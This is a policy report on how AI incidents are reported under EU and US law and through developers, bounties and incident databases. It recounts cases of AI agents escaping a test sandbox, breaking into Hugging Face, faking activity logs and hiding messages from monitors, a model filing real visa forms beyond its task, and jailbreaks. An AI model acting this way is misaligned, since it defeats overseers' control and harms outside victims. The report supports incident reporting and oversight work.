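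The US duties depend on a rule that CISA must write. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The law's deadlines don't apply until a final rule takes effect, so a company should check the rule's status with CISA before relying on or ignoring them.

Under the GDPR, a cloud company is usually a processor, meaning it handles personal data on a customer's behalf. After a breach it must tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer decides whether to notify the authority. DORA similarly makes the bank responsible for notifying the authority, and the bank's contract must oblige the cloud company to help with an incident. EU financial supervisors now also oversee the largest cloud companies directly, and in November 2025 they put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on their list of critical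 suppliers. But neither law gives a cloud company a general duty to report a customer's breach to an AI authority or to the developer of the model involved.

### The AI incidents these laws catch and miss

These laws cover accidents as well as attacks. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data, and NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's patient records by mistake, the deletion could therefore require reports under both.

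What the laws do require is a failure of security. Here is how they would probably treat some typical cases in the EU:

| Event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a cloud company and copies customers' files | Reportable under NIS2 if significant, and under the GDPR if the files contain personal data that put people at risk |
| A bank's AI system fails after an update and blocks payments for a day | Reportable under DORA if the disruption is major |
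| A thief uses stolen keys to generate sexual images | Uncertain: it depends on the losses, and on whether the keys also opened stored data |
| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose while working normally | Not reportable under any of the three |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | Not reportable under any of the three |

These laws fit the stolen-key case badly because the worst harm was to the people in the images, and it came from what the model produced, which none of the laws covers. The customers whose keys were taken lost money, and perhaps nothing else. NIS2's rules did not yet apply when Microsoft found the misuse in July 2024. If the same thing happened today, Microsoft could reasonably argue that the customers had leaked the keys and that its own systems had worked as designed.

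Even a report that reaches a cybersecurity agency may never reach an AI authority. NIS2 requires agencies to inform data-protection authorities when they come across a likely breach of personal data, and to inform other affected countries where appropriate. It predates the AI Act and does not list AI authorities among the bodies agencies must cooperate with, although it has a general clause about regulators under other sectoral laws. An agency can pass on what it learns, within the limits of confidentiality, but it must first recognise that the case concerns AI. The final report under NIS2 must describe the type of threat or the likely root cause. If the victim blames ordinary criminals, as people did at RubyGems in May, the agency will have no reason to contact the AI Office.

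In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some other laws, so that a company could reach all the relevant authorities with one report. The proposal did not cover the AI Act. Adding it, along with a question about whether an AI system may have been involved, would be an easy improvement.

NIS2 is better than the AI Act in that it requires the national cybersecurity agency to respond, where possible, within 24 hours of the early warning with initial feedback, and with advice if the victim asks for it. Organisations can also voluntarily report near misses, which the directive defines, and those outside the listed sectors can voluntarily report significant incidents. A small hosting company that suspects an AI agent of attacking it will probably get help sooner from the cybersecurity agency than from a market surveillance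 authority.

Cloud and hosting companies must report some suspected crimes to the authorities even if there has been no breach. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. In the United States, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and AWS's terms for Bedrock provide for such reports. Neither duty requires companies to search for such crimes or material.

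### Proposals for duties on computing providers

Since hosts know things that developers and authorities do not, several people have proposed that hosts check their customers and report some of them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking, where institutions must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Their scheme would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models.

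In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and network addresses of customers buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing resources. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 contains no such requirements.

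Customer confidentiality is the objection with the most direct evidence. Anthropic redesigned its monitoring because banks, hospitals and law firms had difficulty using a model whose prompts someone else stored, even for 30 days. Many of them hold information that only certain people may see. But this objection applies to reading prompts, which a customer check does not require. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that information that providers mostly already have, such as the number of chips and the pattern of their use, can show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing it has used.

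A register of who trains AI models could help a government watch its critics or favour its own companies. A high threshold would reduce this risk by leaving out nearly all researchers and small firms. A duty to search ordinary customers' prompts for signs of harm would go much further, and in the EU it would probably conflict with the Digital Services Act, which forbids member states and authorities to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or transmit.

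Weak signals are probably the hardest problem. The cases so far suggest identity checks would have caught very little. The stolen keys at Microsoft belonged to legitimate customers who would have passed any check. The agents behind the RubyGems and Hugging Face attacks were OpenAI's own, so whoever supplied the servers would have seen a well-known customer running a normal workload. A criminal can also split work between several providers, buy through a reseller or use a false identity. Identity checks are more useful for finding out who is training very large models that the authorities do not know about.

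Cost matters mostly for smaller companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already verify many business customers and employ abuse teams, and Microsoft argued for a know-your-customer principle in 2023. A small firm renting out a few hundred chips does neither, and strict rules could push its customers to providers in countries without such rules.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these objections. A host that has already confirmed serious misuse of a model it serves could be required to tell the model's developer and the affected account holder within a few days, and an authority if someone has been badly hurt. It could send request identifiers, times and a description of the harm, and leave out the prompts unless the authority had a legal basis to demand them. In the stolen-key case, this rule would have required the host to notify OpenAI in the summer of 2024, months before the lawsuit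 became public.

The main risk is that a host could avoid the duty by investigating less, since it cannot confirm an incident it has not investigated. Legislators could reduce that risk by tying the duty to the monitoring that hosts already promise in their terms, and by protecting hosts that report in good faith from customers' claims. Even then, the rule would not help with traffic that no one stores, or with open-weight models on rented servers, where the host has no prompts to investigate.

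## Reporting to state and federal bodies in the United States

No general US law requires victims, hosting companies or businesses that use an AI system to report harm that the system causes. Older laws require reports in a few fields, such as medical devices, and several federal agencies accept voluntary reports. California's SB 53 added a channel specifically for AI by requiring the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers.

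### California's reporting portal

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters and runs its cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page named after SB 53's official title, links to a portal where the public and developers can submit reports confidentially. The copy of the law's reporting section on the legal website Counsel Stack lists four items that a report must contain:

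- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company that developed it

The list does not include the name of the model or developer, the evidence, or the sender's contact details. An outside observer should put these in the description, along with any request identifiers from the logs.

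Reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or another victim cannot use that act to obtain them. The sender can still publish the same facts. A confidential report may still identify its sender, and Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The victim's privacy is not on that list, so a hospital should leave patients' names out of its report.

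The developer is not on the list of recipients either, so an observer who wants it to investigate should write to it separately and keep proof of the date.

SB 53 gives some protection from retaliation, but only to certain employees of a developer. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A contractor who reviews a chatbot's conversations and notices an incident can use the public portal, but should probably get legal advice first.

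### What an outsider can know

Hugging Face is a useful test of the four items because it was a victim with technical expertise and its own logs. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, several days before it learned that the attacking agents were OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what Hugging Face knew at that point and what OpenAI revealed later.

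| Item | What Hugging Face could have entered on 16 July | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When its own systems recorded the intrusion | When the agents left OpenAI's test environment |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | An AI agent had apparently attacked it | Whether the agent ran on a frontier model, and whether it had deceived its developer |
| Description | A malicious dataset had run code on its systems, and the attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions | Why the agent attacked |
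| Internal use | Nothing | The models were taking part in an internal evaluation |

Most victims would know less, and almost none could say whether the model was in internal use.

The reasons are even harder to give, because they require a legal judgement based on facts that the developer holds. A family may know that someone died after an AI agent changed the settings of a machine. To show that this was a critical safety incident, the family would have to establish that the agent ran on a model above the 10^26 threshold, that the developer or user had lost control of the agent, and that the agent was not just following a bad instruction. Developers do not always publish how much computing they used for training, and the agent's instructions are in somebody else's logs.

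Outsiders can still file a useful report by separating what they saw from what they suspect and writing "unknown" for the rest. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers, so an outsider's honest wrong guess does not violate it. The law expressly lets developers amend their reports when they learn more. It has no such provision for the public, but an outsider can presumably file a second report that refers to the first.

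### What Cal OES must do with a report

Cal OES "shall review" critical safety incident reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The office therefore has no duty to read, acknowledge, investigate or reply to a report from the public. The reporting section sets no deadline for reviewing any report, even one from a developer.

This difference is understandable because anyone can use a public form, and officials could spend months reading complaints about ordinary chatbot mistakes that SB 53 does not cover. But a public report is most valuable when the developer has not filed one, and in those cases the office is not required to review any report of the incident.

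An outsider who reports a cyberattack may still reach people who can help, because state law (also on Counsel Stack) requires California's cybersecurity centre to set up a Cyber Incident Response Team as the state's main unit for detecting and responding to cyber threats. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to pass the team a report from the public about an AI agent, so a victim who needs urgent help should also contact the centre directly.

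According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the Attorney General. The Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

Cal OES does not seem to have published a count of the reports it has received. It must send an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. The State of California's register entry for that report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no filing so far.

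The annual report must contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could omit reports from the public that the office has not read. A low total in January could therefore mean that few incidents happened, that developers did not report them, or that Cal OES did not read the public's reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

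### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that the office said the law is not intended to cover every security breach at an AI company.

For most kinds of incident this is clearly right. The agents used stolen credentials and reached a production database, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The Assembly's analysis shows that this narrowness was deliberate, because amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

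The remaining category, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deceptive behaviour against the developer, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore seems too broad.

Evidence published after Snow testified makes the question harder. In late August, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs fairly clearly deceives a developer's monitoring. The law also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is arguable for agents that had just broken into another company without human direction. Cal OES could reasonably reach the same conclusion again, but the published reasons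 do not settle the point.

An outsider could not have made this argument in July, because all the evidence of deception was on OpenAI's computers. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible, because the bill would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours if they increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm never occurred. These incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

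California could still act under other laws. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed it for information. The Attorney General's ordinary complaint form may therefore be a better choice than the portal for an outsider whose case falls below SB 53's threshold.

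US regulators could also receive information from their EU counterparts. Herbosch notes that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets EU regulators share information from reports such as OpenAI's with them, but only where the two sides have a suitable confidentiality agreement.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

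That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well but doesn't fit most other recent cases. Anyone could edit the German wiki, so the agents that flooded it had no security controls to bypass. The RubyGems packages would probably qualify only if the agents had tried to steal access keys, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The proposal also concerns what developers should monitor, and would not change how Cal OES treats reports from the public.

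OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the request. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said the new costs could shield established companies from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned the Governor in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura added that the protections may still be necessary. That seems right, though a revenue threshold could exempt the smallest firms.

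The state's own proposals go much further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that a group of outside experts had helped to prepare. In the summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main proposals are:

- baseline safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
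- broader reporting of safety incidents
- verified procedures for containing and shutting down models, with power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Officials would then need evidence from outside the company, so outside reports could matter much more than they do now. An order to the developer would not stop people from running model weights they had already downloaded.

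The summary does not explain whether broader reporting would include a duty to review reports from the public. Changing "may review" to "shall review" would be a small amendment, but it would require staff to do the reviews. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

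On 10 November, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and other institutions published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long report on implementing SB 53. The report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats the law as a way to gather evidence, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and public bodies checking those disclosures. Its summary recommends ensuring that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. It also names triage, the sorting of incoming information by urgency, as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

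Triage is especially important for public reports because the law lets Cal OES decide whether to read them. Under existing law, the office could, for instance, read every report that mentions a death or comes from an organisation with logs, and sample the rest. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES, so the office should at least know the arguments.

### New York and Illinois

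Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, generally within 72 hours. The amended law seems to follow California in also accepting reports from the public, but a New Yorker should confirm this with the department. In Illinois, an outsider should first ask the state whether the law has a public channel and which office reads the reports.

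Congress could suspend all three laws. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require the leading developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators. For three years, the bill would also block state laws on the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in that form, California's public channel could disappear along with the rest of SB 53. People could still file complaints under state privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws, which would remain in force.

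### Federal agencies that take outside reports

Each of the main federal agencies takes reports about a type of harm, so the observer does not have to prove that an AI system was responsible. None of these reporting routes was designed for AI incidents.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates break-ins, extortion and online fraud. Victims, or others on their behalf, can file a report with its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and should also call the nearest FBI office if an attack is in progress. The centre does not promise a reply, and senders should keep the original evidence. An intrusion that no human intended may not be a crime, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. The victim can't know on the first day whether it was a crime and should report it anyway.

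The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) concentrates on defence, such as limiting damage and warning other possible targets. Any organisation can report an intrusion to it voluntarily, though some may have reporting duties under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on critical infrastructure. In January 2025 CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents, which covers organisations that adopt AI as well as those that develop it. A deployer can use its checklist even if the developer doesn't cooperate. In a case like RubyGems, it makes sense to report to both CISA and the FBI and to note that the traffic may come from an AI agent.

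The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles unfair and deceptive business practices, including scams and false claims about what a product can do. It enters consumers' reports in a database that police and other agencies can search, and looks for patterns that could justify a case. It does not resolve individual complaints, so someone who lost money to an AI-generated voice imitating a relative should contact their bank first, then the FTC and the FBI. Duball also mentions reports of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

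Outside observers generally have no duty to report. The main exception is for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, a hospital or nursing home must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning of it. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer within the same period, or the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Doctors' offices are exempt, but doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

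Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. That would cover some near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects in time. But the rules apply only to medical devices. Software whose suggestions a clinician can independently check often does not count as a device, and neither does an ordinary chatbot that a patient asks about a dose.

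Anyone, including a pedestrian nearly hit by a driverless car, can send a vehicle safety complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has no deadline for answering. A person can also formally petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. This takes more work because the petition must set out the facts that make an investigation necessary, but NHTSA must grant or deny it within 120 days. NHTSA also requires manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The version of its order that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious ones.

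These five agencies do not cover discrimination. A job applicant who suspects a biased hiring tool can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC must notify the employer within 10 days.

In 2025, the EEOC decided to close charges based only on disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. Biased software often discriminates this way, so a state agency is probably the better place to complain. In California, applicants generally have three years to complain to the Civil Rights Department, and employers must keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. When applicants are slow to discover a harm, those periods suit them much better than the EEOC's 180-day filing deadline or the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

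### The October 2026 process for laboratories

In October 2026 the White House created a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. An announcement by a task force probably cannot create a legal duty unless a statute authorizes it.

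The day after Michael's appointment, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. An incident can meet this definition without harming any outsider. The definition excludes incidents caused mainly by an adversary's instructions, such as commands an attacker hides in a web page.

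Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice version did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, but this still looks like a control incident. Under SB 53 it would almost certainly not be reportable, because it caused no injury and nothing suggests that the model deceived Anthropic.

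Companies can share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The agencies want companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause before the system resumes work.

Deployers and victims do not appear to have access to this process, because Michael's assignment concerns laboratories and the voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents. A bank that tests its own agents might be able to share a near miss with the three agencies, but a company that finds somebody else's agent on its servers has to use the ordinary CISA and FBI reporting channels.

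Victims would also struggle to apply the definition, because it depends on what the operator told the agent to do. A State Department employee could not tell from an incomplete visa application whether a careless person, a fraudster or an unsupervised agent had sent it. If the government extends the process to outsiders, it should let them report suspicious activity and leave classification to people who can obtain the developer's logs.

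Hoefer also warns that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the developer knew and when, which gives developers a reason to report less than they know.

### Where to send a report

Many incidents call for more than one report. For example, a hospital whose dosing software fails after a cyberattack may need to contact the FDA, the manufacturer, the FBI and CISA. It should keep the reference number from each and include it in the other reports, since the agencies may not otherwise link them.

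| What happened | Whom to tell | Does the outside observer have to report? | When the recipient must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is in immediate danger | Emergency services | Usually not | At once, in practice |
| A frontier model may have contributed to a death, an injury or a disaster in California | Cal OES and the developer | No | No deadline; Cal OES need not review the report |
| An AI agent broke into a system or used a stolen account | FBI and CISA | Usually not; CIRCIA may require it | No deadline |
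| A business exposed customers' personal data | The people affected and, in many states, the Attorney General | Yes, under state law; in California, generally within 30 days to the people affected | No general deadline |
| An AI product deceived or defrauded a consumer | FTC and the state's Attorney General | No | No deadline; the FTC does not resolve individual cases |
| A medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | Hospitals and nursing homes: within 10 working days. Patients and doctors' practices: no | No deadline for replying to the sender |
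| An automated vehicle crashed or behaved dangerously | NHTSA | Bystanders and private owners: no | None for a complaint; 120 days for a formal petition |
| A hiring tool appears to discriminate | A state civil rights agency or the EEOC | No, but an applicant who wants to file a charge must meet the filing deadline | The EEOC notifies the employer within 10 days |
| An agent acted without instructions but caused no injury or break-in | The developer; no agency is clearly responsible | No | No deadline |

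## Voluntary reporting to developers, databases and sharing groups

When no law requires a report and no agency is clearly responsible, an outside observer can still report an incident to the developer, a public database or an organisation that coordinates fixes between companies. Recipients often don't share the reports they receive, so it can make sense to send a report to more than one of them.

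| Channel | Who reads the report | Does it become public? | Does it reach an agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's form, security contact or bug bounty | The developer's staff, sometimes after a bounty platform has sorted it | Rarely | Only if the developer passes it on |
| CERT Coordination Center, a software-security body at Carnegie Mellon University | Its coordinators, then the affected companies | Usually, once there is a fix | Possibly, during coordination |
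| AI Incident Database or AIAAIC | The editors | Yes, if they accept it | Only if officials look there |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | MITRE, then member organisations, without identifying details | No | Possibly |

### What developers accept

Many AI companies offer no way to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96, and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI problems.

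Existing policies favour conventional security. They covered copying a model by querying it systematically 90% of the time, and hijacking a model with planted text 71% of the time. They covered harmful output 45% of the time, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) 27%, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) 17%. Yet most of the incidents concerned content when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents.

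A security channel would probably turn away Anna Novak, the cook whom a model confused with a convicted namesake, because she would be reporting a hallucination. She should use the product's ordinary feedback or legal form instead. In the EU, she can also demand under the GDPR that the company correct false data about her, and the company normally has to answer within a month.

OpenAI has several reporting channels, including a form for users to report content and the Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 to pay outsiders for finding certain risks (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers attacks in which planted text hijacks someone's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by an agent if the report shows "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company occasionally runs private programmes for some of them. OpenAI's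 safety and security teams sort the reports and may move them between programmes. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include recommended remedies.

These conditions suit researchers better than victims, who usually see an event once and cannot repeat it. The RubyGems maintainers had thousands of samples, but they could not have made the agents flood the registry again. The agents also seem to have been part of a training run, whereas the bounty is for OpenAI's products.

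OpenAI accepts encrypted reports of security incidents that have already happened, but the information "must be shared unconditionally". A hospital, for example, apparently cannot require OpenAI to keep its logs confidential, so it should remove patients' details before sending them.

### What happens after the report

Few developers say publicly how quickly they will respond, and some reports get no real answer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying the reporting functions in Google's products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A separate form for illegal content comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

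In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, has had better access. The companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. Both writers are campaigning for a different system, and these few cases don't show how often reports go unanswered. But both are specialists with industry contacts, so a patient or a shop owner is unlikely to get a better response.

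A bounty can also restrict who may take part and what they may tell other people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was open only to accepted applicants and covered a single model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants in Anthropic's bounty from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, while OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings and communications. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can submit, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. An outsider should read the terms before submitting, and may want to write to an agency first.

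Going public sometimes gets a faster response from a developer than any reporting form. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki case on a Saturday, one day after outside researchers published their account. OpenAI responded just as quickly in the RubyGems case. But publishing a working jailbreak also makes it available to criminals.

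OpenAI has since started to publish some cases itself. Its voluntary framework of 16 September covers unauthorised actions by models and failures that cast doubt on its safety claims, even when nobody was harmed. THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that a problem may have occurred even if there is no public report of it. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary framework will be enough.

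### One flaw in several companies' models

Some flaws affect many developers at once. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search on freely downloadable models to find strings of odd characters that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies.

Suppose a researcher finds such a string today and it works on models from companies A, B and C. If she tells only A, A can block the string, but B and C remain exposed. A has little commercial reason to warn its competitors, and its bounty terms may forbid her from warning them. To tell all three, she has to find three channels and fill in three different forms. She may also miss a smaller company, D, whose model she never tested.

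In March 2025 more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a remedy. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", as quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Their proposal has three parts, which MIT News summarises:

- a standard report for AI flaws, which Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says would come with rules for good-faith conduct
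- support from large AI companies for outsiders who disclose flaws, including legal protection
- a system for sharing flaws between developers

Researchers need legal protection because looking for harmful outputs often breaks a developer's terms of use. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. Under a "safe harbour", the developer promises not to do either if the researcher follows agreed rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and allowing time for a fix. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies and would probably gain business from the idea, supports it. However, a developer's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, so a researcher who tests models from several developers needs a promise from each.

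The sharing system would work roughly as the CERT Coordination Center has worked for ordinary software since 1988. The researcher sends one report. Coordinators work out which companies the flaw affects, warn them all privately, and set a period during which nobody publishes. Once the companies have had time to fix the flaw, the coordinators publish an advisory and the researcher can take credit. No company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely, and D hears about it along with the others.

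In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a first version of such a tool. They began by comparing 12 existing report forms from developers, security bodies and databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight of the recipients coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 in OpenAI's bounty form to 53 in MITRE's. Developers said they needed the model, its version, how the person had accessed it and the location, but most forms had a field only for the model's name. An outsider can save time by including all four even if the form doesn't ask for them.

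FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the case involves sexual images of children. If the case involves such images, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and takes the report no further. For other cases, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to selected developers, agencies and databases.

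FLARE-AI was at the demonstration stage when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July with *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. These are not in the format that regulators such as the AI Office use, so they cannot replace a formal notice. It is not yet clear whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would tempt thieves.

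### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from the press. Anyone can suggest a case, anonymously or by name, and editors review each one and link it to published reports. A case with no public source may therefore be hard to include, although a court document or an official press release can be used instead of a news story. In late September 2026, the newest case on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, and the newest linked report was number 7977. These numbers are identifiers, so the totals may be slightly lower.

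Cases can take weeks or years to appear in the database. An Australian broadcaster reported on 14 August that an AI note-taking program had falsely recorded that a patient used illegal drugs, and the database listed the story five weeks later, on 18 September. On 16 September, it added a story from October 2022 about a police officer in Kansas who tracked his wife with a number-plate reader. With delays this long, the database can help people study patterns, but it is not a reliable way to stop an incident in progress.

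The OECD describes its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as an automated monitor of media discourse, still in its test phase. The software can find and sort far more news articles than human editors could, but it makes errors, such as the wrong years in its two summaries of the wiki case. The OECD has also designed a common reporting form. When Longpre and colleagues checked in July 2025, some countries were using the form internally, but the public could not submit it.

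Independent researchers maintain AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a collection that accepts public submissions through a ten-field form. Its scope includes controversies, so a disputed hiring tool can qualify before anyone has proved harm. In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database had a process for passing reports on to affected companies or governments. An entry may still reach a developer, since signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to review incident databases.

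The three collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents more than once. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 incidents involving children across them, and warns that different collections may have recorded related events separately. All of these cases came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none included a child's own account.

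Press coverage largely determines which events enter incident databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters: someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of all events passed each filter, only one in sixteen would be included. Sudden, shocking harm to an articulate English speaker is much more likely to pass than slow harm spread over many people. For example, growing emotional dependence on a chatbot may never produce a single event to report, whereas a chatbot's offensive remark can go viral in an afternoon.

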